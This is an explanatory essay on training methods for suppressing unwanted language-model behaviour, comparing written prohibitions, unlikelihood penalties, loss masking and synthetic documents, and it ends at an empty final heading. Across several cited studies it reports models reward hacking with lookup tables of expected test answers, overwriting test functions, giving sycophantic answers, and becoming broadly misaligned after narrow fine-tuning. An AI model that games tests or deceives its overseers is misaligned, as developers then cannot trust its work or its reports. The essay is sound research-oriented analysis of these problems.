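# Prohibitions in training text versus penalties in the loss function

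## What a written prohibition and a loss penalty each do to a model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one by adjusting its weights, the many numbers inside it, until it predicts a very large body of text well. In the process, it also picks up habits they do not want. To counter such a habit with further training, developers can add a written prohibition to the training text, or they can change the training procedure so that updates make the unwanted output less probable.

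Suppose a coding model, when asked for a Python function that generates a key for RSA (a common encryption scheme), sometimes writes `RSA.generate(bits=1024)`. This makes a weak key, since the recommended minimum is 2048 bits. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) adapts this example from a public code repository, where a programmer fixed the flaw by changing that one number. A developer could add documents to the training text that say "never write RSA.generate(bits=1024)", or could feed the model the insecure line and penalise it for predicting `1024`. The two methods change the weights in quite different ways, as a single training update shows.

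### What one update does

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that "1024" is a single token. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training then computes the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard training objective as the sum of this loss over every token of every training text.

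The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that the gradient of cross-entropy at the logits is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. If the next token is "1024" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, its logit gets an upward push of 0.9, and every other token's logit gets a downward push equal to that token's probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses.

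When the model reaches "never write RSA.generate(bits=" in training, the next token in the text is "1024", so the update raises the probability of "1024" there and probably lowers that of "2048", the likeliest alternative, the most. The word "never" is part of the input on which the prediction depends, but it does not affect the sign of the update. A model that has learned that "never write" tends to come before bad code does very well on this loss. The loss also has no term for what the model should write when a user wants a key and the context contains no warning. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, makes the same point about standard training, after experiments in which small models reproduced insecure code about as often with warnings around it as without.

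This argument does not prove that a written prohibition must fail. A model uses the same weights in every context, so an update in one context changes predictions in others, and could make the prohibited behaviour more or less likely. Learning to predict "1024-bit keys are obsolete" might make a model a little less likely to write one. But any such benefit would be a side effect of how the model generalises, because the loss does not directly reward it.

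### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the side effect. Suppose a model can write only a good output or a bad one, in two contexts, a warning and a plain request. The good output's logit is fixed at 0. The bad output's logit is the sum of a shared weight, which applies in both contexts, and a context weight, which applies in only one. The shared weight starts at −2 and both context weights start at 0, so the bad output starts with a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119, in each context.

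One cross-entropy step on a warning that contains the bad output, with a learning rate (the multiplier on the step) of 1, applies an upward push of 1 − 0.119 = 0.881 to both weights involved. The logit rises from −2 to −0.238 in the warning context, and to −1.119 in the plain context because the two contexts share one of those weights. Unlikelihood is a penalty that lowers the probability of a listed output. One unlikelihood step from the same starting weights, on the bad output in the plain context, applies a downward push of 0.119.

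| Update | Bad output after a warning | Bad output after a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Cross-entropy on the warning | 0.441 | 0.246 |
| Unlikelihood on the plain request | 0.107 | 0.096 |

The warning step doubled the probability p of the bad output in a context that the training text never contained. The penalty lowered p in both contexts, but by much less, because its push is proportional to p while the cross-entropy push is proportional to 1 − p. When a behaviour is rare, a step that accidentally teaches it therefore changes its probability more than a penalty step meant to remove it.

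The toy example has only two outputs, so penalising the bad one is the same operation as training on the good one. With a real vocabulary the two differ, because cross-entropy on "2048" raises the probability of that particular output, whereas a penalty on "1024" lowers its probability without specifying which other outputs should become more likely.

The toy also assumes the spillover. Without the shared weight, the warning would have had no effect in the plain context, which would have stayed at 0.119. The important question is how much real models share, and Ren gives the general formula. To a first approximation, when a model is updated on one example, its log-probabilities on another change by the learning rate times the product of three factors: the gap between prediction and target on the trained example, the similarity of the two examples as measured by the model's gradients, and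 a normalising factor that keeps probabilities summing to one. (In the toy, the similarity is 2 within a context and 1 across contexts, so the plain logit moved half as far.) In a demonstration on handwritten digits, one update on an image of a "4" raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a "9", which looks similar, and had almost no effect on a "0". In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose that the same mechanism explains some hallucinations, where a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases it learned from the answer to question B. A warning that contains code and a request that calls for the same code are plausibly much more similar than questions A and B, though neither work tests such a pair.

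### Letting the model read a token without learning to write it

A token in training text is both a target, through its own loss, and context for the predictions that come after it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) treats these two roles separately. Loss masking, the standard way to remove the target role, keeps the token in the input but counts its loss as zero. In SFT, developers usually mask the user's prompt because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model should learn to produce the response and not the question. For models that use tools, *What Broke & Why* (2026) says developers must mask whatever the tools return, since the model did not write it.

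The effect of "never write 1024" depends on where the developer puts it. In an ordinary document or the assistant's own reply, the model is trained to predict every token of it. In a masked user message, the model reads it as context but isn't trained to predict it. A developer can also mask just the dangerous span and keep the loss on the explanation around it.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tested this last option in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025). They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts about fictitious authors and tried to stop it from writing the authors' names. The model produced a name in 34.3% of its answers after ordinary training, 4.1% when they masked the names, and 1.5% when they applied an unlikelihood penalty to the names. When asked about the authors, the masked and penalized models still gave fully correct answers about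 21% and 22% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary training and 3.5% for the untrained model.

Masking removed the incentive to produce names, and this was nearly enough to stop the model from copying them. That is a bit surprising, because the model copied names from the questions 57.5% of the time before any fine-tuning, and masking does not lower the probability of a name at the masked position. A likely reason for the fall is that pronouns and other sentence openings still carried loss, so the model learned to use them where names would have gone.

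The penalty also affects text it does not target. In a separate experiment on toxic Reddit posts, the same team measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text; lower is better) on harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen. Perplexity was 17.14 after masking the toxic passages and 17.91 after penalising the worst of them, so the penalty had made ordinary Reddit text slightly less likely.

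### How much of the work the penalty does

Jingxuan He and colleagues built a training method, SafeCoder, around pairs like the two RSA snippets. It applies cross-entropy loss to the secure version and an unlikelihood penalty to the insecure one, and masks the code they share so that only the security-relevant tokens contribute to the loss. On StarCoder-1B, a small coding model, the share of secure programs rose from 62.9% with ordinary instruction tuning to 92.1% with SafeCoder. It reached 87.0% without the penalty, so the secure examples produced most of the gain. On Phi-2, the share rose from 69.9% to 90.9% with SafeCoder but only to 79.0% without the penalty, so the penalty produced more than half of the gain.

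Training on good examples suppresses bad code because raising the probability of "2048" lowers the probability of "1024" at the same position. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) compared training on about 860 secure/vulnerable pairs with SafeCoder's penalty against plain SFT on the same number of secure snippets. Across four models, the results of the two methods were within three percentage points of each other. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the secure-only set covered twice as many combinations of flaw and programming language, which may have made up for the missing penalty.

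Neither ingredient generalized very far. On types of flaw absent from its training data, SafeCoder improved only one of four models, Mistral-7B, by almost ten points. The other three stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

SafeCoder's examples came from programmers on GitHub, so they are off-policy data, meaning text not written by the model in training. On-policy data consists of responses sampled from that model. The distinction matters more for a penalty than for a good example, because a line the model would hardly ever write has almost no probability for a penalty to reduce. Welleck and colleagues faced a related limit in their work on repetitive text. Their token-level penalty acted only on continuations of human-written text, whereas a model in use continues its own text. They therefore added a second version that samples continuations from the model and penalises repetition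 in them.

### What "suppressed" can mean

Suppose the developer reports that the training worked and the model has stopped writing 1024-bit keys. This could mean several things. The model may write them less often when nobody mentions key length or security. It may write them less often even when the prompt makes them more likely, for example by including old code that already uses 1024. It may have lost the ability to write them, and would fail even if someone asked for a 1024-bit key to test a legacy system. Or it may no longer describe the flaw, and so cannot explain it or spot it in a code review.

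A developer normally wants the first two effects and would regard the last as damage. These effects do not always occur together. After the warning step in the toy example, the bad output is nearly twice as likely with the cue as without it, so a test that used only plain requests would miss the higher rate. Wang and colleagues had to measure name-writing and factual knowledge separately because a model's low score on one does not indicate how it would score on the other.

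Counting weak keys can also miss the larger part of the change. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also found the effect with insecure code, and after both off-policy SFT and on-policy reinforcement learning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the more familiar finding that fine-tuning makes models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that in the original experiments, insecure code produced the effect, but not when it was given a benign educational framing.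 Context can evidently change how broadly training generalises, even when the target tokens are insecure code in both cases.

Researchers still disagree about why it spreads. The OpenAI study traces it to internal features that represent misaligned characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* for an explanation closer to Ren's similarity factor. They found that test prompts drew out less misbehaviour the further they lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If they are right, the measured rate of a behaviour depends heavily on which prompts the tester chooses.

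### A prohibition in the prompt

Most people who tell a model "never do this" are writing a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. The instruction's effect depends on how earlier training taught the model to respond to such instructions, and it lasts only while the instruction is in context. The effect can also be modest. He et al. added security instructions to the prompts of four instruction-tuned models, which raised the share of secure code by only about 2 to 8 percentage points, even when the instruction named the exact flaw to avoid. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may well comply better.

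A developer can build this dependence on purpose. If the developer puts the prohibition in a masked prompt and secure code in the response, the update raises the probability of "2048" given the prohibition, which teaches the model to act on the prohibition when it is present. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) masks an invented marker token in the same way, so that the model learns to condition on the marker without learning to write it.

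Training a model to write prohibitions can undermine prohibitions in the prompt. Enkhbayar tried 15 system prompts on the code problem after training. Instructions to write secure code had no effect, while a statement that the model's training might be compromised reduced the insecure code to zero. This was one small study, but the toy example suggests a reason to take the failure seriously. After the warning step, the bad output was most likely when the context was the warning itself, and a user who types "never write 1024-bit keys" creates a very similar context.

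## Putting warnings around examples of the behaviour

The loss does not directly reward a model for obeying a written prohibition, so only experiments can show how a warning affects the model's answers to plain requests. Enkhbayar directly tested warning-framed data, which is training text that pairs an example of the unwanted behaviour with a statement that it is wrong or forbidden. Enkhbayar reported that the warnings had almost no effect, but only part of that result is solid.

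### The experiment on vulnerable code

Enkhbayar fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on different kinds of text. One version trained on unlabelled vulnerable code, and another on vulnerable code wrapped in labels such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". A third trained on prose about vulnerabilities, such as explanations of SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a database query), and a fourth on passing mentions of vulnerabilities in fiction and news. A control version trained on extra secure code. Every training set also contained ordinary clean code, to imitate a realistic mix. Enkhbayar then asked each version for database queries, file operations and login code, and counted the outputs that contained the vulnerable patterns.

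| Training text | Vulnerable outputs | Count, if out of 30 | Outputs containing the warning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 16.7% | 5 | 0% |
| Vulnerable code, no warning | 83.3% | 25 | 0% |
| Vulnerable code inside warnings | 76.7% | 23 | 100% |
| Prose description without code | 33.3% | 10 | 12% |
| Indirect mention | 23.3% | 7 | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 3 | 0% |

The paper does not give the number of outputs behind these rates, but they suggest 30 per condition, the smallest sample in which all six rates correspond to whole numbers of outputs. A sample of 60 would also fit if all six counts were even. The 12% rate for leaked warnings does not fit a sample of 30, since three outputs would be 10% and four would be 13%, so the counts in the table are a reconstruction.

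If there were 30 outputs per condition, the comparison between warned and unwarned code is too small to show that the two rates are equal. The rate was 6.7 percentage points lower with warnings, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 27 points to an increase of about 14. Enkhbayar correctly calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable, but an experiment of this size would often miss a useful improvement. Even with 60 outputs per condition, the interval would run from a reduction of about 21 points to an increase of about 8.

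The evidence is much stronger for the comparison with the untrained model. Training on code with warnings raised the rate of vulnerable outputs by 60 percentage points, with an interval from about 40 to 80. This comparison also matters most in practice, because a developer who adds warnings wants fewer vulnerable outputs than before, and this model produced more than four times as many.

The remaining rows are weaker evidence than they seem. Enkhbayar reports that even prose descriptions doubled the rate, but the interval for that increase runs from about −5 to +38 points, so there may have been no increase. The indirect mentions and the extra secure code each differ from the untrained model by two outputs. All these intervals cover only chance variation between outputs, and a second training run with a different random seed could move the rates further.

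### Code that carries its own warning

The warning-trained model included the warning text in every output. Does a model that writes vulnerable code under a "DO NOT USE" comment count as having learned the prohibition?

The model put the warning on all of its outputs, but only 77% contained the vulnerable patterns, so about a quarter had a warning on code without the flaw. It had learned a template for answering coding requests that didn't distinguish bad code from good. The warning still alerts users, and the model had learned a true association, that people put such comments on vulnerable code. But a filter that searched for the comment would throw away everything the model wrote.

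The leaked warning may have caused much of the vulnerable code. By starting with "DO NOT USE", the model created the context in which training had made vulnerable code likely. Enkhbayar measured the entropy of the outputs (how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens) and found it low except for spikes at formatting boundaries, such as the switch from code to a warning comment. This is consistent with the model producing its own cue, without the user having to supply it.

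If this is right, masking the warning should help, because the vulnerable code would stay tied to a cue that the model does not write itself and that plain requests rarely contain. Enkhbayar did not test this. The closest evidence comes from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, which compares otherwise identical training runs with and without masking its invented marker token. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the model trained with masking was markedly safer under an ordinary assistant prompt and kept slightly more capability. Self-triggering might explain the improvement, but the cause is still unclear, and an invented marker is very different from an English warning, so the result is only suggestive.

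### Shared features and attempted repairs

Enkhbayar instead proposes that the model uses the same internal mechanisms to warn about vulnerable code and to write it. Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that researchers try to match to recognisable concepts. One feature, associated with code execution, reached a strength of 150 to 180 when the model generated vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and stayed below 20 when it generated safe code. A linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) trained on vulnerable outputs without warnings also recognised those with warnings with full confidence.

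This evidence doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it. Both sets of outputs contain vulnerable code, so any feature that responds to vulnerable code would behave this way. A better test would use text that describes the flaw without the code. The model must also represent the warning somewhere, since it printed the warning every time. And the features came from Gemma-2-2B, a different model from the one that produced the rates in the table.

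The probe also failed when a vulnerable output opened with a conversational line such as "Here is an example". Its score fell to about 0.10, while safe code without a preamble scored 0.99. Enkhbayar treats this as a way for bad outputs to evade detection. It also casts doubt on the earlier perfect score, because a probe that ranks safe code above vulnerable code is probably responding in part to layout.

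Enkhbayar then tried to use prompts to undo what the model had learned. Asking the model to act as a security expert, or to reason about security first, had no effect, and telling it that security didn't matter raised the rate of vulnerable code from 7% to 20%. The only prompt that reduced the rate told the model that its training might be compromised. But the 7% starting rate is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the rate was 76.7% for the warning-trained model and 16.7% even for the untrained one. If the sample was again 30, 7% is two outputs, so the prompts asking for secure code had almost nothing left to reduce, and the prompt that worked removed only two vulnerable outputs. Both the failures and the success are therefore weak evidence about whether prompts can undo the training.

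Holding four of the suspect features at zero while the model wrote left the rate at 88%, higher than anything in the main table. But fine-tuning the model with the features held at zero, a form of concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), cut the rate to 0%, with a modest loss on a standard coding test. Enkhbayar infers that the association is spread widely through the weights, so only retraining can shift it. That may be right, but the paper has no matching run of the same fine-tuning without the features held at zero, so further fine-tuning alone might have lowered the rate.

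### Warnings around documents about cheating

In August 2026, one researcher tried something similar in an informal project that took a couple of days. The researcher studied reward hacking, which means passing a test or pleasing a grader without doing the task, and used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated articles, posts and reports that treat a claim as true, to instil that claim. One group of models, all versions of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on documents that described particular coding hacks as real. A second group trained on the same kind of documents after a language model had added warnings to the beginning and end of each that the content was false. Both groups, and a third that had not trained on any such documents, then went through reinforcement learning on 93 coding problems with faulty tests.

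When asked about reward hacking in general, models trained on the documents mentioned the specific hacks far more often than models that weren't, whether or not the documents carried warnings. The models trained with warnings and those trained without them also cheated more than the other models during reinforcement learning, at roughly similar rates.

This is very weak evidence about warnings, because each group had only two runs and the runs differed a lot. On a combined score for misaligned behaviour, taken before reinforcement learning, the runs with one random seed scored 0.062 with unwarned documents and 0.147 with warned ones. With the other seed the order reversed, to 0.142 unwarned and 0.073 warned. The untrained models also spent most of their training learning the required answer format, which left them less opportunity to discover a cheat.

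The models mostly ignored the hacks in the documents. Instead, they wrote lookup tables that returned the expected test answers, a hack the documents had not described. So the project shows little about whether a document with warnings teaches the behaviour it contains. It does suggest that the warnings did not stop the models from learning that the hacks exist. A developer might welcome that, since a model that reviews other people's code should know about them.

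### Whether to show the example at all

The simplest choice for a data author is to leave out the bad example and explain the problem in words. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the rate was 43 points lower with prose descriptions than with code that carried warnings, and the interval for that difference was about 21 to 66 points.

Leaving the subject out is riskier. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models that saw only safe text with models that also saw treated versions of harmful text, starting at different points in pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue a harmful prompt. To make the treated text, a language model rewrote many of the harmful passages to explain the danger and turned the worst into dialogues in which an assistant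 refuses. Some versions also had warning tags. The comparison favours explaining harmful material over hiding it, but it did not test quoting the material verbatim with a warning on top.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) instructs its rewriting model to put disclaimers before sensitive ideas and to word each sentence so that it is safe when read alone. The second rule suits the loss function because the model being pretrained never trains on a sentence that the developer would mind it repeating. Under this rule, "never write RSA.generate(bits=1024)" would become something like "RSA keys need at least 2048 bits, because shorter ones are easier to break". Base models trained with the full recipe completed harmful prompts 11% of the time, compared with 44% after standard pretraining. The recipe also included refusals, moral lessons and warning tags, so these results can't show how much the sentence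 rule contributed.

### Where the warning goes

If a warning comes after the bad code, the code's tokens receive the same training as they would with no warning. If the warning comes first, it becomes part of the context, so some of what the model learns about the code may depend on the warning being present. This is a reason to put the warning first, so long as the model doesn't learn to write the warning itself. The argument rests only on how training works. Enkhbayar did not compare positions, and the reward-hacking documents had warnings at both the start and the end.

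The same reasoning favours putting the label in the prompt, where the usual masking keeps the model from learning to write it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NAT* on agents, models that solve problems by calling tools such as a calculator. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,000 successful attempts at maths problems and 10,000 failed ones. The prompt asked for a correct solution in each successful example and an incorrect solution in each failed one. At test time they used only the prompt for correct solutions.

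| Training data | Accuracy on maths problems | Incorrect tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 35.6% | 3.6% |
| Successes and unlabelled failures | 44.4% | 10.5% |
| Successes and labelled failures | 46.9% | 7.9% |

Labelling the failures removed a little over a third of the tool errors that training on them had added. The model trained with labelled failures still made more than twice as many tool errors as the one trained only on successes. Adding labelled failures would have been a mistake if the aim had been to stop incorrect tool calls.

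Accuracy still rose, apparently because the failed attempts, which came from GPT-3.5, contained a good deal of sound reasoning. When Wang, Han and colleagues used failures from a much weaker model, average accuracy over four maths tests dropped below that of training on successes alone, from 55.9% to 52.7%. A bad example may be worth including for the good material around it, but only if the developer wants that material enough to accept some of the bad behaviour too.

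Another option is to train the model to predict the warning and use that prediction to filter its outputs. *Safety Pretraining* inserts a special warning tag at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of their length, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. When the model later writes an answer, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations where the tag is most probable. The tag never appears in safe text, so its probability helps identify harmful continuations, whereas the warnings on Enkhbayar's outputs were uninformative. Sam and colleagues found that this search produced the safest outputs when the tags had been in the data from the start of pretraining.

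A tag of this kind doesn't stop the model from learning the harmful text around it. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) partly addresses this by changing the loss after the flag to penalise any departure from the original model's predictions, which keeps the rest of the harmful passage from becoming more likely. However, some of the harmful tokens before the flag are still trained with the ordinary loss, so the model learns a little of the harmful text the method is meant to catch.

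### Which tokens to leave out of the loss

If the bad example has to stay in the data, the developer can mask it, though researchers disagree about whether this is necessary.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that masking errors, or excluding them from the loss, was mostly unnecessary. They pretrained models on synthetic maths problems whose solutions contained deliberate wrong steps, each followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and then another attempt. With a 50% chance of inserting an error at each step, average accuracy rose from 91.8% to 97.5%. Masking the errors gave almost the same result, 97.7%. With a 20% error rate and no masking, the models rarely reproduced the errors, backtracking fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 50%, they backtracked two to four times per problem, and masking reduced this.

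Fu, He and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *AgentRefine*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on game-like tasks in which an agent makes a mistake, receives feedback and corrects itself. When they stopped masking the mistaken turns in the loss, the success rate fell on four of five tasks and stayed the same on the fifth. It fell from 48.5% to 29.9% on household tasks and from 7.7% to 3.3% on science tasks. (They describe the science result as a drop of nearly 75%, but these figures give 57%.) On four of the five tasks, removing the mistakes and corrections entirely was also worse than masking the mistakes. The agents seem to have benefited from reading mistakes but done worse when they were also trained to write them.

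Ye and colleagues' explanation of their result may account for some of the disagreement. With a 20% error rate, a correct step is still the most likely continuation, with a probability of 80%. Even at 50%, if a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, each correct one has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. A model that favours likely tokens will still choose a correct one. Their errors were random, so no particular mistake became a good prediction.

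By this reasoning, a written prohibition is close to the worst case, because it repeats one specific mistake, such as "1024", until that mistake is the best prediction. The studies also differ in the stage of training. Ye and colleagues found that models pretrained on error-free solutions gained little from fine-tuning only a small set of added weights on the same error-and-correction data, with or without masking. So a developer who adds warned examples during fine-tuning has little reason to count on their more encouraging result.

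Masking also works with imprecise labels. In an experiment on toxic Reddit posts, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues masked both the definitely toxic sentences and the doubtful ones without trouble, whereas an unlikelihood penalty on the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. The masked model recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same posts, and it wrote fewer of them. Its outputs still became somewhat more toxic as the researchers added more toxic text, but the increase was much smaller than under normal training.

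One reason may be that masking leaves the bad tokens in the context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* studied corrupted words in training text and found that masking the loss on those words recovered none of the damage they did to the model, because later predictions still relied on them. Keeping the loss and adding a flag that later predictions could use recovered about 40%. The damage was to general language ability, so the figures don't transfer to a forbidden behaviour. Still, a developer might reasonably combine a mask on the bad tokens with such a flag.

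Replacing the tokens is more thorough than masking them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters to be ignorant of medicine, either by masking medical tokens or by also replacing them with a placeholder. To bring the largest models back to normal on medical text, an adversary needed about four times as much retraining data after replacement as after masking. The models with replaced tokens also learned to refuse medical questions more readily. Replacement is therefore better when a model shouldn't know something at all. It would be unsuitable for weak encryption keys, because a model that has never seen "1024" in this setting can hardly point it out in someone else's code.

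## Describing the wanted conduct instead

Putting a warning around insecure code leaves the code in the training text. A developer can instead train on text that describes how the model behaves and contains no example of the unwanted behaviour. Such descriptions have both improved and worsened models' behaviour on tasks that did not appear in the text. But the effects are often modest, and later training has weakened or erased several of them.

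### How a description can change behaviour

Suppose a document contains the sentence "Claude never cheats on tests", where Claude is Anthropic's family of models. As with a written prohibition, training on this sentence can change what Claude does in a test only through generalisation. A model that answers as Claude predicts what Claude would write next, and it can draw on what it has read about Claude. This is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which facts in a model's training text change its behaviour even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

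In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) propose that when safety training did not cover a situation, a model falls back on expectations about AI from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where much of the text about AI is science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4, given a fictional chance to sabotage cancer research, misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that part of its good conduct was tied to the name. On this account, new documents about AI work by changing the model's expectations.

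Some behaviours are easier than others to describe without performing them. "The AI declined to blackmail the engineer" mentions blackmail but contains no blackmail letter. "Never write RSA.generate(bits=1024)" contains the insecure code itself, so a description of the wanted conduct would have to leave that line out, as in "asked for an RSA key, the assistant chooses at least 2048 bits". Enkhbayar's prose condition also left out the code and did far less harm than code with warnings, but it described vulnerabilities rather than what an assistant does about them.

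Developers usually produce these descriptions by SDF. They write a short list of claims and have a language model write documents consistent with them. The claims can be of any kind, including that some behaviour is acceptable. In Kutasov and colleagues' published pipeline, Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts documents for each subtype, rewrites every draft and scores the results so that the developers can drop the poor ones. Developers then train a model on the documents with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, typically starting from a base model, which has only been pretrained. Many researchers call a stage like this, between pretraining and fine-tuning, midtraining. Chat training follows, so that the model answers as an assistant.

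The pipeline's instructions forbid quoting a model behaving badly, because models "could learn that this is how they behave". This is the same worry raised about warning labels, and here the developers avoided the problem by leaving such examples out.

The documents could also be written as conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude explains them. Kutasov and colleagues compared documents and chats containing the same material about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should think and act. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers' explanation is that models learned most of their facts from documents, whereas a chat answer on an unfamiliar subject may teach the model that the assistant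 makes things up.

### Documents about a model that never cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested quite directly the effect of writing that a model "never" does something. They generated 92 million tokens of documents from four claims: Claude will never reward hack, it aims above all to fulfil the user's intent, Anthropic's training environments are secure against hacking, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn reward. A second set, of 150 million tokens, reversed all four claims and added three that tied reward to hacking. Neither set contained an example of a hack.

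They then gave the models tasks that made a hack tempting, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. Another model judged whether each response was a hack and whether the notes written before it contained reasoning about how to maximise reward. The table gives the rates for the largest model in an internal series and for Haiku, a smaller Claude model.

| Measure | No documents | "Never hacks" documents | "Always hacks" documents |
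|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The "never" documents removed about a quarter of the hacking, and the opposite documents nearly doubled it. Both sets used reward-hacking terms about equally often, so the difference in hacking probably comes from what they claimed about Claude. Enkhbayar could not show such an effect for warnings, because the labelled and unlabelled code gave rates too close to tell apart.

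Still, 1.2 percentage points is a small improvement, and the effects did not appear in every model. The "never" documents did not reduce hacking in the smallest model of the series, which had trouble staying on task, and the "always" documents did not increase it in the second largest. Some of the criteria were also loose. One was whether a review used excessive superlatives, which an honest reviewer might do, so even a model with no tendency to cheat could have scored above zero.

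The rise in reasoning about reward is a drawback. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the fourth claim, because documents arguing that honest work earns the most reward also present reward as something Claude thinks about. The documents reduced the behaviour but taught part of the motive for it. A data author can probably avoid this by choosing reasons that don't appeal to that motive, such as "users need code that works" rather than "cheating earns less reward".

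After light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the "never" documents also reduced sycophancy, which here means tailoring political answers to the user's stated views. The effect on a flagrant kind of cheating, overwriting the function that tested the model's code, was too small to judge. Haiku tried this in 0.02% of cases without any documents, 0.01% with the "never" documents and 0.09% with the "always" documents.

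### Mentioning the bad option in order to reject it

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put such documents into training from the start. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, of which about 1% described an AI in a high-stakes situation choosing between a good action and a bad one. To measure misalignment, they asked each model to choose between two such actions. They had generated the documents from most of these questions, while the rest came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The last column of the table gives the misalignment rate on the questions with matching documents, after fine-tuning and preference training (training on pairs of better and worse responses), with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

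| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices | On textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Ordinary, with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| With documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

These documents did mention bad conduct. Tice and colleagues told the model that wrote them to explain why the AI acted as it did and "why it would not do the other alternative action", without repeating either option word for word. In one document, an AI that reviews code finds a security flaw. Overlooking it would spare the AI an audit, but the AI rejects that as deception and reports the flaw. The model that chose misaligned actions 9% of the time had trained on about 7.5 million such documents. So text can describe and reject misconduct and still leave a model less inclined to it, at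 least when the misconduct is an action and the text only paraphrases it.

The documents about misaligned AI presented the same pairs of options with the choice reversed. Both groups of models therefore read about both options, and the gap between 9% and 51% depends on which option the AI took and the reasons it gave. Nobody tested aligned documents that left out the rejected option, so mentioning it may have helped, done nothing or done some harm. Fiction about kind and steadfast AIs, which rarely involved such choices, worked much less well, but many of its tokens were plot and scenery, and it was also much less like the test.

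A model that guesses at random would score 50%, so the base models, at 45% and 51%, may have had little preference. The drop to 9% is therefore better evidence that the aligned documents taught a good preference than that they removed a bad one. Tice and colleagues did produce a clear bad preference, with a score of 74%, when they added documents about misaligned AI only in the last billion tokens of training.

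After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining scored better than the ordinary one, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. When the misaligned documents were added late, the rate was 43%, so timing seems to matter a good deal. Adding aligned documents late took about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding them throughout, and both versions ended at 9%.

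The preference for aligned choices did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on aligned documents.

### What later training leaves

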